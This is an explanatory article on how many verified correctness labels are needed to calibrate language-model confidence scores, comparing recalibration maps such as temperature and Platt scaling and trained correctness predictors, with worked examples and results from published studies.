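# How Many Verified Labels It Takes to Calibrate a Model's Uncertainty

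## Confidence, calibration and the labels they need

A language model can give each of its answers a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 customer questions for a company and gives 600 of the answers a confidence of about 0.95. The company wants to send those 600 without review and have its staff check the other 400. If the confidence is accurate, about 30 of the 600 are wrong. If it is not, the number could be several times higher, and no error message would appear. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured such a case in Laya, a model that picks one option from a list. On questions with eleven or more options, its mean confidence was 0.95, but only 72.2% of its choices were right. At that rate, about 167 of the 600 unreviewed answers would be wrong.

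The company has to decide how many of the 1,000 answers to check, and the right number depends on what the checks are for. Checking all of them would show which are correct but would defeat the purpose of using the model. Ten checks take little work and may expose gross overconfidence, but probably little else.

A gold label, or correctness label, is a trusted verdict on whether one answer is correct. It can come from an expert, from comparison with a reference answer, or from running the model's code against tests. A proxy signal is a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to correlate with correctness, but does not verify it. One example is whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

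A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues also found that a 110-layer image classifier was much more confident than it was accurate, while a five-layer network of an older design was close to calibrated. Developers of current language models rarely publish the equivalent figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none, so anyone who wants to know how well calibrated these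 models are has to collect labels.

### Where confidence comes from

Confidence scores have four common sources. One is the probability a language model assigns to its whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). This product shrinks as answers get longer, and the model's probability is split among different phrasings of the same fact, so the score reflects wording as well as correctness.

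Stated confidence is the number a model writes when prompted for its confidence, such as "90%". Self-consistency is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that agree in meaning with its main answer. If 16 of 20 agree, the confidence is 0.8, but this requires generating 20 extra answers. A trained predictor is a component attached to the model that takes the model's internal state as input and outputs the probability that its answer is correct. It is usually trained on gold labels.

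Only the trained predictor normally needs gold labels before it can produce a confidence score, which may explain why the others are popular. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 widely used methods in medical consultation. Ten use token probabilities, 13 use consistency and four use stated confidence.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose the company has checked 100 answers and the model used only three levels of confidence. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

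| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

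Here N is the number of answers, M the number of groups, and n, acc and conf are the size, accuracy and mean confidence of each group. For the table this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.14. Real confidences take many values, so analysts first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and with few labels it is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

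Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the absolute confidence values. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties get half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

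The table contains 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, which form 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Each of the 40 correct answers at 0.90 outranks the 30 wrong answers in the lower groups, which gives 1,200 correctly ordered pairs. Each of the 15 correct answers at 0.70 outranks the 15 wrong ones at 0.40, which adds 225. Another 700 pairs are ties within a group, and each counts as half, which adds 350. The AUROC is 1,775 / 2,400, or 0.74.

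That is a realistic value. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models that reason at length before answering. On mathematics, a single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71, and self-consistency over eight answers reached 0.79. These figures depend on the set of answers as well as the method of scoring them. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) warns against comparing ECE or AUROC across systems unless their answers are identical. For instance, if a model improves until it gets every easy question right, its remaining errors are all on hard questions, where they may be harder to tell from correct answers. Its AUROC may then fall even though the model has become more useful.

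Now replace the model's three scores with a single one. It gets 60% of the answers right, so let it report 0.60 every time. All 100 answers fall into one group, confidence and accuracy match, and the ECE is zero. But all 2,400 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The company would know that about 400 of its 1,000 answers are wrong and would have no idea which. Compare this with a correction that keeps the three groups apart and gives each its observed accuracy:

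| Scores for the three groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 (original) | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 (average accuracy) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.80, 0.50, 0.25 (accuracy of each group) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

The last column is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and the overconfident original has a better score than the perfectly calibrated constant, even though the constant has the better ECE.

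In practice, models can behave much like the constant score. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, though many of the answers were wrong. They then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalised the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few common values until the average matched its accuracy.

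*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split for Thermometer, a method that rescales a model's probabilities. Averaged over five sets of factual questions, Thermometer had an ECE of 0.06 but an AUROC of only 0.59. Plain self-consistency had a worse ECE, 0.16, but a much better AUROC, 0.74. Thermometer mostly lowered confidence on all questions alike, towards the model's average accuracy.

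Whether stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers is better calibrated varies between studies, and so does which one better separates right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 842 questions. Recalibrated stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among ten answers (0.033 against 0.068), but also half the resolution, which measures how far the accuracy of different confidence groups spreads around the overall average. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) reported roughly the reverse in older models, where sampling repeated answers gave good calibration but weak discrimination, while stated confidence ranked answers fairly well but was poorly calibrated. A low ECE alone is little evidence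 that scores rank answers well, whatever their source.

### Three jobs for labels

Gold labels can be used to correct confidence scores that are too high or too low, train a model to identify wrong answers, or check the result. Labels contribute something different to each use, so the number needed presumably differs too.

The last row of the second table corrects the size. This needs only a recalibration map, a function fitted on labelled answers that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fitted such a map to the confidence that the model Ministral-3-8B stated on a set of science questions. The ECE dropped from 0.58 to 0.003, while the AUROC stayed at 0.695.

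The ranking did not change because the map's only input was the raw score. Answers with the same raw score get the same calibrated score, even if the questions are very different, and a map that only stretches or squeezes the scale keeps the answers in the same order. A fitted map can improve the ranking when the raw score ranks answers backwards. For another model in the same study, the probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.33 on questions about obscure people and things, and the fitted map raised it to 0.69, largely by reversing the order. If a score carries no information about correctness, refitting it cannot add any.

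Teaching a predictor to rank answers by their risk of being wrong requires more than a confidence score. The predictor reads the question, or the question and the answer, and learns from labeled examples what distinguishes wrong answers. It may have millions of adjustable weights, while a simple calibration map has one or two. A company that wants to send the riskiest 400 of its 1,000 answers to staff needs such a predictor, unless a proxy signal already ranks its answers well.

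Checking the result means estimating ECE, AUROC or accuracy on answers that were not used for fitting. The corrected scores in the second table have an ECE of exactly zero because the same 100 answers set the corrections. A lookup table that stored all 100 verdicts would also reach an ECE of zero on those answers, with an AUROC of 1, but would be useless on a new question. Khan and Misri reduce the number of extra labels this takes by cross-fitting. They split the labelled questions into parts, fit on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been tested. Each label is therefore used for both fitting and checking, but never in the same round.

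Kapoor and colleagues used labels for all three jobs in one study. They drew about 20,000 graded answers from 16 public datasets to train their predictors, held out 2,000 to correct the size of the scores, and tested on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The number of labels given in a paper's abstract may cover only some of these jobs. Ni and colleagues report near-optimal discrimination with 1,000 labelled questions, but those are only the gold-labelled questions used for training. They used another 70,709 labelled questions for evaluation. A research group can take test questions from public datasets, but the company with its 1,000 customer questions has to pay for its test set too.

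### What counts as one label

Published label counts also use different units. Khan and Misri count items, where an item is one question answered once. A language model wrote the questions to fit chosen labels, then labelled them again without seeing its first choice, and the researchers dropped the items on which the two labels disagreed. "Accuracy" in their study therefore means agreement with that model, and a company that fits its scores to such labels inherits the model's errors.

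Kapoor and colleagues count graded answers. For questions without answer choices, GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer by comparing it with a reference. The researchers also graded a sample in five subjects by hand. The accuracy measured by GPT-3.5 differed from the accuracy measured by hand by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in both anatomy and elementary mathematics. With GPT-4 as the grader, the average difference was 4.5 points. Label errors of that size matter when the aim is to bring the gap between confidence and accuracy below 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

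Ni and colleagues count each question as one annotation, but each annotation includes separate verdicts on 20 sampled answers. The training target is the share of the 20 that are correct, so their 1,000 annotations contain 20,000 verdicts. Producing these verdicts took little human effort because each question came with a reference answer and a model did the matching. Where no reference exists, as with a legal opinion or a long piece of code, an expert might have to read all 20 answers. A predictor also learns less about other questions from 20 verdicts on one question than from single verdicts on 20 different questions.

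When labels come from human annotators, the unit counted can be a single opinion. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives an example in which 100 annotators answer each of 40 questions, so 4,000 opinions yield 40 majority verdicts. Even with that many annotators per question, an option with 60% of the vote does not necessarily have a 60% chance of being correct. Whether it does is also a question of calibration, and testing it requires knowing the correct answers by other means.

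The best way to divide a fixed number of opinions among questions depends on what the confidence should match. If experts disagree because a question has no single right answer, the sensible target may be the spread of their opinions. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that fitting to majority votes misses this target. Using one opinion per example, from an annotator drawn at random, came within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE achieved with the full set of opinions. For matching the spread of opinions, one opinion on each of 1,000 questions would be more useful than 100 on each of ten.

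## Correcting the size of confidence scores with a few dozen labels

Researchers commonly use four recalibration maps. They differ in how many parameters they fit, which largely determines how many labels they need. A map can have as few as one parameter, which ten labelled answers may be enough to set roughly.

### Four standard maps

Temperature scaling works on models that give a probability to each of several options. Such a model first computes a raw score for each option, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before this step:

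$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here K is the number of options and z the logits. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. To find T, Guo and colleagues minimise the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log q for the correct options on labelled questions. In practice this can mean trying 60 values of T and keeping the one that gives the lowest sum. A company that has stored only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

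Platt scaling needs only the confidence c in the chosen answer and a verdict on whether that answer was right. It fits two numbers, a and b:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The number a stretches or compresses the scale, and b shifts it. For the questions with eleven or more options, on which Laya was very overconfident, Khan and Misri obtained a = 0.25 and b = −0.45. These values lower a confidence of 0.999 to 0.78 and one of 0.95 to 0.57.

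Histogram binning sorts the labelled answers by confidence, divides them into B bins and replaces each confidence with the share of correct answers in its bin. It therefore fits B quantities, one per bin. The earlier example used histogram binning with three bins to correct 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25.

Isotonic regression also produces a staircase, but the data determine where the steps fall. It looks for the function f that minimises the squared error and never decreases:

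$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(c_i) - y_i\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(c) \le f(c') \text{ whenever } c < c'$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual algorithm starts with one step per distinct confidence. Whenever a step is higher than the next one, it merges the two and takes their average. Suppose five answers with confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 turn out wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so they merge at 0.5, and the map becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The number of steps has no fixed limit and can grow with the number of labels. Isotonic regression is neither more nor less general than binning, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out: it is free to place its steps anywhere, but histogram binning can give a higher bin a lower score.

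### Why fewer quantities need fewer labels

A bin's accuracy is estimated by averaging the few labels that fall into it. If 80 labels are split evenly among eight bins, each average uses ten labels, and at a true accuracy of 0.8 its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. Temperature scaling uses all 80 labels to fit a single number, but it can only flatten or sharpen the scores, so more labels will not help it correct other kinds of miscalibration.

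Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, use a standard approximation that puts both effects into one formula. They measure error by log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the true outcome. For a map with d fitted quantities and n labels:

$$\text{expected excess loss} \approx \delta + \frac{d}{2n}$$

The second term is the cost of estimating d quantities from n labels, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. The first, δ, is the floor: the loss that remains, relative to the best flexible map, even with unlimited labels. A simple map wins as long as n is below

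$$n^* = \frac{d_{\text{flexible}} - d_{\text{simple}}}{2\delta}$$

As an invented example, suppose one map has a single fitted quantity and an excess loss that never falls below 0.01, while a more flexible map has eight fitted quantities and no such floor. With 50 labels, their excess losses are 0.02 and 0.08, respectively. With 1,000 labels, they are 0.0105 and 0.004. The two maps have equal excess loss at 350 labels, and the flexible map has the lower loss beyond that.

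Khan and Misri measured this trade-off for all four maps. They divided Laya's 1,065 questions into four groups by question type and number of options. They fitted a separate map to each group because the groups needed opposite corrections, and a single temperature for all of them made calibration worse. They varied the cap on labelled items per group from 10 to 320 and tested the maps on held-out items. They measured calibration by macro-ECE, the average of the four groups' ECEs, which was 0.143 before any correction.

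A temperature fitted on ten items per group (40 labels in total) reduced macro-ECE to 0.089. Raising the cap to 320 reduced it only slightly more, to 0.078. The other maps did worse with few labels, and the table gives the number of items each map needed to get below 65% of the original error, or about 0.093. The last two columns show macro-ECE with all the labels available.

| Map | Quantities fitted per group | Items per group to get below 0.093 | Error on the items used for fitting | Error on held-out items |
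|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 10 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt | 2 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Histogram | up to 8 | 40 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic | no fixed number | 80 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling from 40 items per group onward and ended with the lowest error, 0.046. Histogram binning and isotonic regression perfectly fit the labels they were trained on. On new items, they needed four to eight times as many labels to get close to temperature scaling, and ended about level with it.

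These results come from one small model and synthetic items labelled by a language model. The test items came from the same generator as the fitting items, which favours every map. A second language model agreed with 1,028 of the 1,065 labels, and on those items alone the temperature still roughly halved the error, from 0.138 to 0.070. The four groups contain 681, 270, 89 and 25 items, and a fifth of each is always held out, so at the "320 per group" end of the curve only the largest group supplies 320 labels. Part of the remaining 0.078 is noise, because even perfectly calibrated scores show some ECE in groups of 25 or 89 items. The ordering of the maps by label needs matches the formula and is probably more general than the exact counts.

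Small samples can also make a map fail completely. In the group of 25 items, isotonic regression gave every answer a confidence of exactly 0 or 1, as it did to three of the five answers in the example above. A company that accepts everything above 0.9 would treat the answers scored 1 as certain. With Platt scaling, the standard fitting procedure pushed the slope a as high as 79,820 when confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly in a small group. Khan and Misri prevented this by limiting the size of each fitting step.

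More flexible maps can worsen calibration even with thousands of labels. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 labelled images to calibrate a 110-layer, 100-class classifier. Fitting a single temperature reduced its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the 100 logits and has 10,100 parameters to fit, raised the ECE to 25.5%.

How well a calibration map works depends on more than the number of parameters it fits. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of maps in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, though not on language models. Plain matrix scaling barely improved on a single temperature. A version with the same number of parameters, but with penalties that limit them according to the number of samples and classes, ranked first among the multiclass maps. For two-class problems, smooth Platt-type curves did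 best. Binning often lowered ECE but worsened the Brier score, because it gives the same value to answers that had different original scores.

When confidence scores are far off, even isotonic regression can work with few labels. In *BAS* (2026), it reduced the ECE of five language models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, typically from 60–90% to low single digits. For the one model tested with different numbers of labels, relatively small sets gave most of the gain. When confidence exceeds accuracy by 60 points or more, most of the correction is a downward shift shared by nearly all answers, and a rough estimate of the model's accuracy is enough to make that shift.

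### Fitting a curve before binning

Histogram binning has one advantage that smooth maps lack. It outputs only B distinct values, so one can check each value against the accuracy of the answers that receive it. A smooth map can give every answer a slightly different score, and errors in opposite directions inside a bin then cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proposed a method, scaling-binning, that keeps the B values and avoids most of their cost in labels. It divides the calibration data into three parts and proceeds in three steps:

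1. Fit a smooth map g, such as Platt scaling, to the first part.
2. Apply g to the second part and choose bin boundaries so that each bin receives the same number of answers.
3. Apply g to the third part and replace every score in a bin with the average of the g values there.

Histogram binning would average the labels in the last step, and that average is noisy because each label is zero or one. With 1,000 labels and 100 bins, each bin has ten labels, so at an accuracy of 0.8 the standard error is about 0.13. The g values in the same bin might all lie between 0.79 and 0.81, so their average varies very little. The remaining error comes from fitting g, which has few parameters and can use labels from the whole range of scores.

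Kumar and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples their method needs to reach a calibration error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε² + B, where B is the number of bins. For histogram binning, it grows in proportion to B/ε². With ε = 0.05 and ten bins, the two expressions equal 410 and 4,000. These figures omit unknown constants, so they are not estimates of how many labels to collect, but they show that the method needs fewer samples because B is added to 1/ε² rather than multiplied by it. The second and third steps don't use correctness, so a company could run them on unchecked answers and reserve all its gold labels for the first step.

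In an experiment with 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. However, scaling-binning's guarantee is relative to the best curve in the chosen family. If no Platt curve fits the model's errors well, binning the curve's output will not reliably correct the poor fit.

### Building in the likely shape of the error

CORDIAL, the method that gave Wang and colleagues' paper its name, reduces the need for labels by assuming more about how the model goes wrong. It is for answers on an ordered scale, such as the number of stars that a reviewer gave a product. The model reads the review and returns a probability for each rating. CORDIAL treats this as the reading of an imperfect instrument and corrects it with five quantities:

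- a temperature τ, which flattens or sharpens the reading
- an offset o, for readings that are consistently too low or too high
- a gain s, for readings that squeeze or exaggerate the scale
- a concentration κ, which controls how far the true rating tends to lie from the corrected reading
- a strength ρ, the weight of the reading against the overall frequency of each rating

In one of the method's two forms, the corrected probability of rating z is

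$$\hat{p}(z) = \rho \sum_{y} q_\tau(y)\, G(z \mid s y + o) + (1-\rho)\,\pi(z), \qquad G(z \mid c) \propto e^{-\kappa (z-c)^2}$$

where q is the model's reading at temperature τ and π the frequency of each rating among the labels. A reading of three stars with an offset of one and a gain of one becomes a distribution centred on four. A temperature cannot do this, since it only spreads probability out or draws it together and never changes which rating is most likely. The need was real in the data: on Amazon reviews the true ratings tended to be higher than the model's readings, and on transcripts of spoken opinions they were closer to neutral.

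With so few labels, several settings of the five quantities fit about equally well. CORDIAL therefore averages the predictions of 300 plausible settings, starting from the assumption that little correction is needed. It then takes a weighted average of the result and three conventional maps. Averaging over settings sometimes made a large difference with ten labels or fewer, but made none with 100 or more.

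Wang and colleagues tested CORDIAL on three categories of Amazon reviews and on the transcripts, with four language models. It had the lowest log loss of nine methods in all but four of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and label count, which ranged from 5 to 100 labels. On the main model, which has 7 billion parameters, CORDIAL needed only 20 labels to equal the three conventional maps combined without it and fitted on 28 to 54. Dirichlet calibration, a flexible map that fits 30 quantities for a five-star scale, needed 79 to 132. The log losses on beauty products show both sides of the trade-off:

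| Method | 20 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.052 | 2.052 |
| Temperature | 0.766 | 0.743 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 1.181 | 0.539 |
| CORDIAL | 0.596 | 0.541 |

Ten times as many labels hardly improved the temperature. Dirichlet calibration was much worse than CORDIAL at first, but matched it by 200 labels and was clearly better at 500. The formula for n* had predicted a crossover at 565. On the other datasets, Dirichlet calibration became clearly better at 500 to 2,000 labels, within a factor of two of the predictions.

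The gain seems to come from the assumed structure. When less structured corrections replaced the five-quantity one inside the same weighted average, the advantage at 20 labels disappeared. But each label here is the true rating, which shows the direction and size of the model's error. A label that only marks an answer as wrong gives less information, and most questions have no ordered scale of answers on which an offset would make sense. CORDIAL could help the company if its model rates the urgency of customer requests from one to five, but it couldn't help with free-text answers.

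### Setting a temperature without labels from the task

The five quantities in CORDIAL have the same meaning on every dataset, so Wang and colleagues could also learn their likely values from other datasets. The benefit was modest and shrank as the number of labels from the target task grew. Thermometer extends this idea and uses no labels from the target task.

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network ψ that takes a language model's internal representation φ(x) of a question x and outputs a temperature. During training the network sees labelled questions from many tasks, and its weights change so that the temperature it gives for a batch of questions from one task makes the correct answers more probable. For a new task it needs N unlabelled questions and averages its outputs over them:

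$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi(\varphi(x_n))$$

Shen and colleagues tested Thermometer on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B using the 57 subjects of MMLU, training it for each subject on the other 56. Thermometer reduced the average ECE from 0.260 to 0.078. A temperature fitted with all the target subject's labels gave 0.062, and a single temperature learned from the other subjects, without adaptation, gave 0.119. Ordinary temperature scaling needed about 30 labels from the target subject to match Thermometer.

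On these exam questions, using Thermometer worked about as well as having 30 labels per subject. It learned from labels in 56 related subjects, and its results were much weaker with only five subjects. The advantage also depends on how alike the tasks are. On 23 more varied tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, Thermometer was no better than the single shared temperature, within the margin of error.

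DACA (Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment) needs no correctness labels from any task. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and be helpful. The model after the first stage, the pretrained model, is often fairly well calibrated, while the second stage tends to make it overconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the first model's confidence to correct the second's. They give both models the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions, keep the questions on which both choose the same option, and find the temperature that brings the final model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's. The loss for one question is

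$$L(\tau) = \mathbf{1}[\text{same choice}] \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i(\tau)}$$

where p are the pretrained model's probabilities and q those of the final model at temperature τ. The first factor is 1 if the models agree and 0 if they do not.

Without that factor, the temperature comes out too high. Suppose the final model gives option A a probability of 0.94 and the other three options 0.02 each, while the pretrained model gives B the highest probability and A only 0.20. Raising the temperature can lower the final model's probability for A only to 0.25, where all four options are equally likely, so the best match is an infinite temperature. But the pretrained model's low probability for A is a poor guide here, because the further training may have corrected a mistake. With enough questions like this, the fitted temperature makes the final model underconfident.

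On MMLU, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels reached 9.7%, but it had only a small labelled set per subject, so this comparison shows only that DACA can match temperature scaling when labels are scarce. The pretrained model used as a reference can come from a different developer. With three pretrained models as references, the ECE of GPT-4o on medical exam questions dropped from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, and the best-calibrated reference gave the lowest ECE.

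That dependence is the main weakness. If the pretrained model is badly calibrated on a company's questions, DACA will copy the error, and only gold labels can reveal it. The method also sets the temperature on questions where two models agree, which are presumably easier than average, then applies it to all questions. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that bringing back a moderate share of the disagreements can improve calibration, but that the benefit fades as the share approaches all of them. It weights each disagreement according to how much pretrained models support the final model's choice.

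### What a single map leaves unchanged

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to stated confidence for 22 combinations of model and task. The slope a was positive in all of them, so the scaling kept the answers in their original order. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers either, though it gives all answers within a step the same score.

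Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it uses the probabilities of all the options. Suppose a model answers two questions with 12 options each. On the first, it gives its choice 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly. On the second, it gives its choice 0.85 and the rest to one rival. A temperature (T) of 2 changes the two confidences to 0.47 and 0.70, which reverses their order. But these shifts depend only on T and how the model divided its probability. The labels are used only to set T, so the method can't learn from them which kinds of question the model gets wrong. This is consistent with the low ECE and weak discrimination that Ni and colleagues reported for Thermometer.

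If the company's model is as overconfident as Laya, a few dozen labels can therefore bring the expected number of errors among the 600 unreviewed answers close to the true number. But if the company fits one Platt curve to all its answers and reviews the 400 with the lowest corrected confidence, they will be the same 400 as before.

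## Learning from labels which answers are wrong

To change which 400 answers its staff review, the company needs a correctness predictor, trained on gold labels to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training one is an ordinary classification problem. The company collects questions like those it expects, has the model answer them and grades the answers. Each graded answer is one training example, with y = 1 if it is correct and y = 0 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to minimise the average log loss over the n examples:

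$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

where p is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. Unlike a recalibration map, the predictor takes thousands of numbers that depend on the text, so it can separate two answers with the same raw confidence.

### Probes and adapters

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The simplest predictor, a linear probe, takes the list h for the last token and computes p = σ(w·h + b). Training sets only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged, or frozen. If the list has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters to fit. Kapoor and colleagues used a slightly larger probe, a small neural network that reads the last layer.

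A probe can use only what the frozen layers already represent. Fine-tuning changes the layers themselves, but adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. With r = 8, the value Kapoor and colleagues chose, training adjusts 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. Removing the adapters restores the original model, so the company can answer questions with the original and switch the adapters on only to score the answers.

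Kapoor and colleagues tried LoRA in two forms. In one, they put a small neural network on top of the adapted layers, as in the probe. In the other, they asked the adapted model in words whether the answer was correct and used the probability of the option meaning "yes".

These predictors often have more weights than there are labels. The approximation for recalibration maps, d/2n, doesn't apply in those cases because it assumes many more labels than weights. For a linear probe with 4,097 weights and 1,000 labels, it would give an excess log loss of about 2, while guessing 0.5 every time has a total log loss of only 0.69. Developers can use fewer labels by restricting the weights. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compresses h into fewer numbers before fitting. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) describes stopping a probe's training when its ranking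 of validation answers no longer improves, which requires setting aside some labels for validation.

For LoRA, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the adapted model's predictions for the answer's tokens move away from the original model's. The penalty needs no additional labels because it compares the two models' predictions. Averaged over six models, the ECE was 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it. The AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the penalty mostly corrected the size of the scores.

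### How many graded answers are enough

Kapoor and colleagues trained predictors on 200 to about 20,000 graded answers and tested them on MMLU questions with the answer choices removed. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat two simpler baselines, which were to ask the original model whether its answer was true and to measure agreement among ten sampled answers. ECE and AUROC kept improving with more graded answers, but more slowly after about 5,000, and 1,000 gave most of the benefit of 20,000.

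The researchers held out another 2,000 labels for temperature scaling, in addition to the 1,000, so the ECE figures depend on up to 3,000 labels. The AUROC figures depend only on the training labels, because temperature cannot change the order of the scores when there are only two outcomes, correct and wrong. A few dozen labels are enough to set a temperature roughly, so a company could probably hold out far fewer than 2,000.

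Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a similar number of labels was enough with a different training loss. In *ConfTuner*, they used LoRA to train models to state their confidence as a number. They tried 500 to 10,000 training questions, with one graded answer each, and found good performance on five datasets from 2,000 onward. The improvement depended on the model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. The Qwen model got 29% of these questions right, so most of its remaining calibration error must be overconfidence. A recalibration map could probably remove much of it with a few dozen more labels.

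Estimates for probes vary more. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) describes a probe that uses measurements from the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which other tokens each token draws on. The probe's performance levelled off at about 10,000 of the 50,000 examples. Kale's count leaves out most of the gold labels, which makes a few hundred appear to be enough.

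Kale predicts correctness before the model writes its answer, which would avoid generating answers that are likely to be wrong. A teacher probe was trained on gold labels to predict correctness from the model's internal state after the answer. A second probe, which read the state before the answer, was trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. With 25 examples, the second probe was better calibrated than one trained directly on 25 gold labels, and its improvement levelled off at 300 to 400 examples. These examples need no gold labels of their own because they use the teacher's estimates, but the total should include the labels used to train the teacher, which came from the full training split of about 1,000 graded answers.

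How the labels are spread over questions also matters. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports on probes that estimate how often a model would answer a question correctly if asked repeatedly. Probes trained on ten graded answers per question did about as well as those trained on 100.

Whether a probe is enough depends on the task. Kapoor and colleagues found that probes beat the simpler baselines on multiple-choice questions, but that open-ended questions required LoRA. Li and colleagues compared three predictors built on the same Llama model, using averages over HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, and four other datasets.

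| What training changes | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A final linear layer with random starting weights | 0.634 | 0.200 |
| A final linear layer that starts from the model's own output weights | 0.656 | 0.131 |
| Adapters inside the model | 0.674 | 0.108 |

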